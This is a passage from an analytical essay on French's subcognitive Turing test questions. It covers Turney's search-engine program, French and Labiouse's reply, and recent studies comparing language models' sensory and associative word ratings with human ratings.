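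Segersven and Henttonen also sorted all 178 rounds by the reasons the judges gave. In 14 rounds, judges relied on signs that a candidate had a body, had senses or was in a physical place, and they were right no more often than chance. In 73 rounds, they relied on memories, tastes and feelings, and they were right slightly more often than chance. Judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 rounds, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in only 2.

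Fourteen rounds is a small sample, and even a method that was right 70 percent of the time would get seven or fewer right about once in eleven attempts. The sorting was also difficult, and the two researchers at first disagreed on 39 percent of the rounds. Still, the result fits Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about human experience were among the least effective.

The Finnish judges improvised their questions. A judge who asks what it is like to swim in a cold lake has to decide whether the description she gets sounds real, and a language model can draw on many such descriptions. With the finger experiment, she would know the right answer before she asked. The climbers were in between, because they had no prepared experiments but could compare what the model wrote about fear with their own experience on the rock.

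## Can a machine learn the answers from text?

If a machine can describe a cold lake from what swimmers wrote, it may also learn the rest of the human subcognitive profile from text. French's fourth premise rules this out. Within a year of the 2000 paper, a computer scientist tried to refute that premise with a search engine.

### Turney's program

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed with French that the Turing test is too hard, since a truly alien intelligence would fail it. But Turney thought a disembodied machine could answer subcognitive questions, and tried some of French's own on PMI-IR, a program for finding synonyms. The program used the search engine AltaVista, which indexed about 350 million web pages in English. To measure how strongly two terms are associated, it counted the pages where they occur within ten words of each other and divided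 by the number of pages that contain one of them. On 80 synonym questions from a test of English for foreign students, PMI-IR got 74 percent right. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 percent.

For the "Flugly" questions, Turney assumed that people judge a strange name by familiar words with a similar spelling, so he searched for words beginning with "Flu". For the actress question, the program counted the pages that had such a word near "actress" and contained "glamorous", then divided that count by the number of pages with both "actress" and "glamorous". The other two searches paired "movie" with "accountant" and "teddy" with "bear".

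| Role | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All pages for the role | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| Teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

Turney had decided beforehand that the lowest share would become a 1 and the highest a 10, with the rest scaled in proportion. The accountant's share is about 14 percent of the way from the lowest share to the highest, which gives a 2. This matches the order French predicted, although he expected the accountant to score much higher.

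This evidence is weak. One role had to get a 1 and another a 10, whatever the counts were, and a program that ordered the three roles at random would match French one time in six. The only page for the actress was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, and the word near "actress" was "Fluid". Without that page the actress would still have come last, but two more like it would have put her ahead of the accountant. The bear's 421 pages are more convincing, because many of them presumably contain "Fluffy", one of the words French thought "Flugly" brings to mind.

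The smell ratings are just as uneven. The program compared how often each phrase occurs near "nice" and near "bad". The ocean got a 7, based on 270 pages for "nice" and 107 for "bad". Newly cut grass got a 10 because of one page. A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got a 5 only because the program found no pages for either word and defaulted to the middle of the scale.

Turney checked the ratings only with an informal survey, and admitted that a large poll would have been more persuasive. He defended this by arguing that French had made a claim about what is possible, so a rough first attempt that gives human-like answers is enough to cast doubt on it.

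### French and Labiouse's reply

French and Labiouse replied the same year by trying the program on new questions. Their 26 students rated lawyers as most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated them as most like computers, cats and telephones, and put slimeballs (1.06) below kangaroos (1.17). French and Labiouse then had it rate 20 common first names, ten male and ten female, as names for a father and then for a mother. It rated "John" best for both, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

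They explained that the program finds synonyms because writers dislike repeating a word, so "blunder" often appears near "mistake". Writers have no similar reason to mention banana splits near medicine. But people can still rate a banana split as medicine, for example by remembering the ice cream they got after having their tonsils out. As for the parents, a text that mentions a father usually mentions a mother nearby, so a name that appears close to one word will also appear close to the other.

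Part of the failure may have a simpler cause, a missing correction for word frequency. The full formula behind the program divides by the frequency of both terms. Turney left one out, which does no harm as long as that term stays the same, as the "Flu" words did. French and Labiouse don't report the searches they ran, but if they followed Turney's pattern, they divided by the frequency of "lawyers" or "father" every time and never corrected for how common the other word was. Common words would then get high ratings whatever they meant. This fits the results, since web pages mention computers and telephones far more often than slimeballs, and John is a very common name. The reply therefore shows that Turney's program fails, but not that the same 350 million pages lacked the information.

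### Striking out the questions a machine can answer

French and Labiouse proposed that, if programs improved, the interrogator should drop any question that a known program could answer well. They would concede only when she had no questions left.

This turns the premise into a prediction that someone will always find questions the programs fail, however good they become. The prediction may be reasonable, but no particular program's success could refute it. It also no longer depends on the machine not having lived a human life, because any imitation may have gaps.

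Suppose the interrogator applies the same procedure to a person, asking 1,000 rating questions and keeping only those where the answer is more than one standard deviation from the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, she will have about 320 questions left. The person's tastes are presumably fairly stable, so if she asks those questions again, the person will look quite unlike the rest of the population. In a real game the procedure still helps her identify the machine, because she has not selected the questions against the human candidate. But a machine's failure on questions chosen because it got them wrong before is not evidence that only a human life could have taught it the answers.

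### French's second thoughts in 2012

French came close to giving up the premise in *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, a short essay published in *Science* in April 2012. He imagined devices that record everything millions of people see, hear, say and read, with sensors for touch and smell added later. Researchers had already recorded about 85 percent of one child's waking life up to the age of three. French thought that such data, with good enough software, could let a machine answer questions about bodies and associations, such as whether "Flugblogs" would be a better name for a computer company or for air-filled bags that people tie to their feet to cross swamps. He asked whether it was "so far-fetched" that a machine could use a record of your lifetime's sensory input to build a subcognitive network similar enough to yours to pass the test.

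In December, French (2012) was again convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, but for different reasons. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* grants that vast data should let computers answer questions about people's reactions, emotions and feelings that would have been hopeless ten years earlier. French now expected computers to fail forever on questions about such things as ring fingers, misspelled words and how long people take to multiply large numbers. French had conceded much of what the teddy bears were meant to show, and relied more on quirks that programmers can look up and imitate.

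French imagined a machine that could learn from recordings of whole lives. Language models learned mainly from text, so any success they have with the profile is stronger evidence against the premise.

### How language models rate the senses

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models and people rated about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words for seven general qualities, such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience things through six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. The models got the same instructions as the people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from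 text alone, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

The models agreed well with people on most of the general qualities and less well on the senses and actions. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives median correlations for the OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 scored 0.64 on the general qualities and 0.35 on the senses and actions together, and GPT-4 scored 0.77 and 0.57.

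The 2025 version also tested whether a model resembled individual people less than they resembled one another. For each kind of rating, the models did no worse than another person in this many comparisons:

| Kind of rating | Comparisons | Model no worse than another person |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Bodily actions | 20 | 2 |

All six successes on senses and actions came from GPT-4, which fell short on two senses, hearing and smell. The text-only models did not match people on any sense or action, as French would have predicted. But neither did Gemini, even though it was trained on images as well as text.

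However, these people rated how strongly they experience something by smelling it, while French asks how nice it smells. The closest measure in these data is the general rating of how good or bad something is, and both OpenAI models' ratings had correlations of about 0.9 with people's. Liking the ocean is not quite the same as liking its smell, but a machine could still be poor at predicting how much people notice a smell and very good at predicting whether they enjoy it.

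Even when rating words for smell, the larger models do better than the title of Xu and colleagues' paper suggests. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, tested four OpenAI models on 3,611 of the words that people had rated for the senses. For smell, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o each had a correlation of about 0.57 with people's ratings, while the correlation between two random groups of ten people was 0.56. For taste, all three figures were between 0.47 and 0.48. GPT-3.5's correlation for smell was only 0.26. The human benchmark is lenient, because an average over ten people still contains a good deal of chance. But none of these models had ever smelled anything, so GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 must have come from something else.

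High correlations can also hide errors that French's interrogator would notice. GPT-4o rated "teatime" 4.4 out of 5 for taste and 3.8 for smell, where people gave 2.7 and 1.8. The measure Lee and colleagues used to compare all six senses at once counts this as very close agreement, because it depends on the proportions between the ratings and not on their level. French's interrogator compares the ratings themselves, so she would see that the candidate rates everything as too intense, at least until its builders told it to give lower ratings.

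Tests of factual knowledge about smell are less relevant to French's questions. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others on 1,010 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 64.4 percent right. Most of the questions are about named chemicals, such as which of two molecules smells more pleasant, and an ordinary person would have to guess at many of them. The models scored about 7 points higher on average when given the molecules' names than when given a notation for their structure. Makri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on associations between words, as Turney's program did.

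### Training on people's answers

The machine's builders can also run polls and train the machine on the results. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words for six senses and five kinds of action, then tested it on 1,572 words. The correlation between its ratings and people's rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, and smell also improved little. Training on Dutch ratings improved the model's English ratings too.

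The training did not carry over well to a new task. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings, its ratings hardly improved, and those for smell did not improve at all. This helps the interrogator, since she can switch from ratings to comparisons or either-or questions. But builders who expect this can train on several formats. Wu and colleagues did not try that or use a larger model.

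Two other studies tested how much information about the senses a machine can find in the way people use words. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, learned from the contexts where the word occurs. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used simple statistics to predict Chinese speakers' ratings from these lists. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the real ratings and were worse for taste and smell than for sight and hearing. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, made similar predictions for English but found the smallest errors for taste and smell.

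Both results can be right. Most words have nothing to do with taste or smell, and the Chinese speakers' average ratings for these senses were only 0.5 and 0.6 out of 5. A program that always predicts a low number will therefore have a small average error, even if it cannot tell which of two foods smells stronger. French's interrogator would ask about things that have a smell, so the correlations are more relevant to her than the average error.

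Gupta and colleagues also tested invented words, which were French's answer in 1990 to builders who store the results of polls. They generated pronounceable nonsense words and used BERT, an older Google language model, to predict from the spelling which sense or action each would suggest. "Crilollering", for instance, was supposed to suggest hearing. They then showed 281 students seven nonsense words at a time and asked which three were most related to a given sense or action. For six of the eleven senses and actions, the students chose a word more often the higher the program had rated it. The correlation was 0.73 for sensations inside the body and 0.69 for hearing. There was no clear relationship for smell or touch.

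Gupta and colleagues asked people what invented words suggested to them, which French had not done with "Flugly". The students' choices followed some shared pattern, and a program trained only on text had learned part of it. Some of this pattern may reflect ordinary knowledge of English. Words containing "tion" tended to suggest inner sensations, perhaps because real words like "emotion" and "sensation" do. But French also explained "Flugly" by its resemblance to real words, and a machine can learn such resemblances from text. Inventing a word therefore keeps a machine from relying on stored answers, but the machine can still use what it has learned about similar words.

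### Free associations and the spread of answers

The interrogator may do better if she asks what comes to mind instead of using rating scales. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 293 abstract nouns to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and asked for four associations with each noun. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and actions, feelings and inner states, social life, and mere associations between words. People had done the same task in an earlier experiment.

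The models gave too many word associations and too few feelings. No model's pattern across the nouns correlated above 0.37 with the human pattern, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The people had answered in German and the models in English, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result, 0.33 against 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for explicit ratings of 751 nouns instead, the best model reached 0.76, against 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

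This is the best recent evidence for French's premise, and it suggests that French chose the wrong kind of question. Models match people's ratings fairly well when the question names the scale, but they don't produce the same associations as people unprompted. However, the human figure compares averages over many people, while the human candidate in a Turing test is one person, whose four associations per word would match the average much less closely. The models also weren't told to imitate a person, and might mention more feelings if they were.

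The models' patterns also resembled one another much more than they resembled the human one. The striking-out procedure can therefore help even an interrogator who has never seen the machine she will face. She can try her questions on other models, and the questions that expose those models will probably expose the machine too.

The studies provide little evidence on whether models reproduce the spread of human answers as well as the average. Xu and colleagues averaged four runs of each model for their main comparison, and Lee and colleagues and Chlapanis and colleagues averaged ten. But Xu and colleagues' comparison with individuals offers a hint. In ratings of how good or how exciting things are, all four models resembled individual people more than those people resembled one another. One would expect this of a machine that stays close to the human average. Such a machine wins under French's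 rule unless the interrogator also checks for normal human scatter.

To test whether a model can avoid this, researchers would have to give it a different character in each game and compare the variation between characters with the variation between people. None of these studies did so, used French's own list of questions, or included a model released after May 2026.
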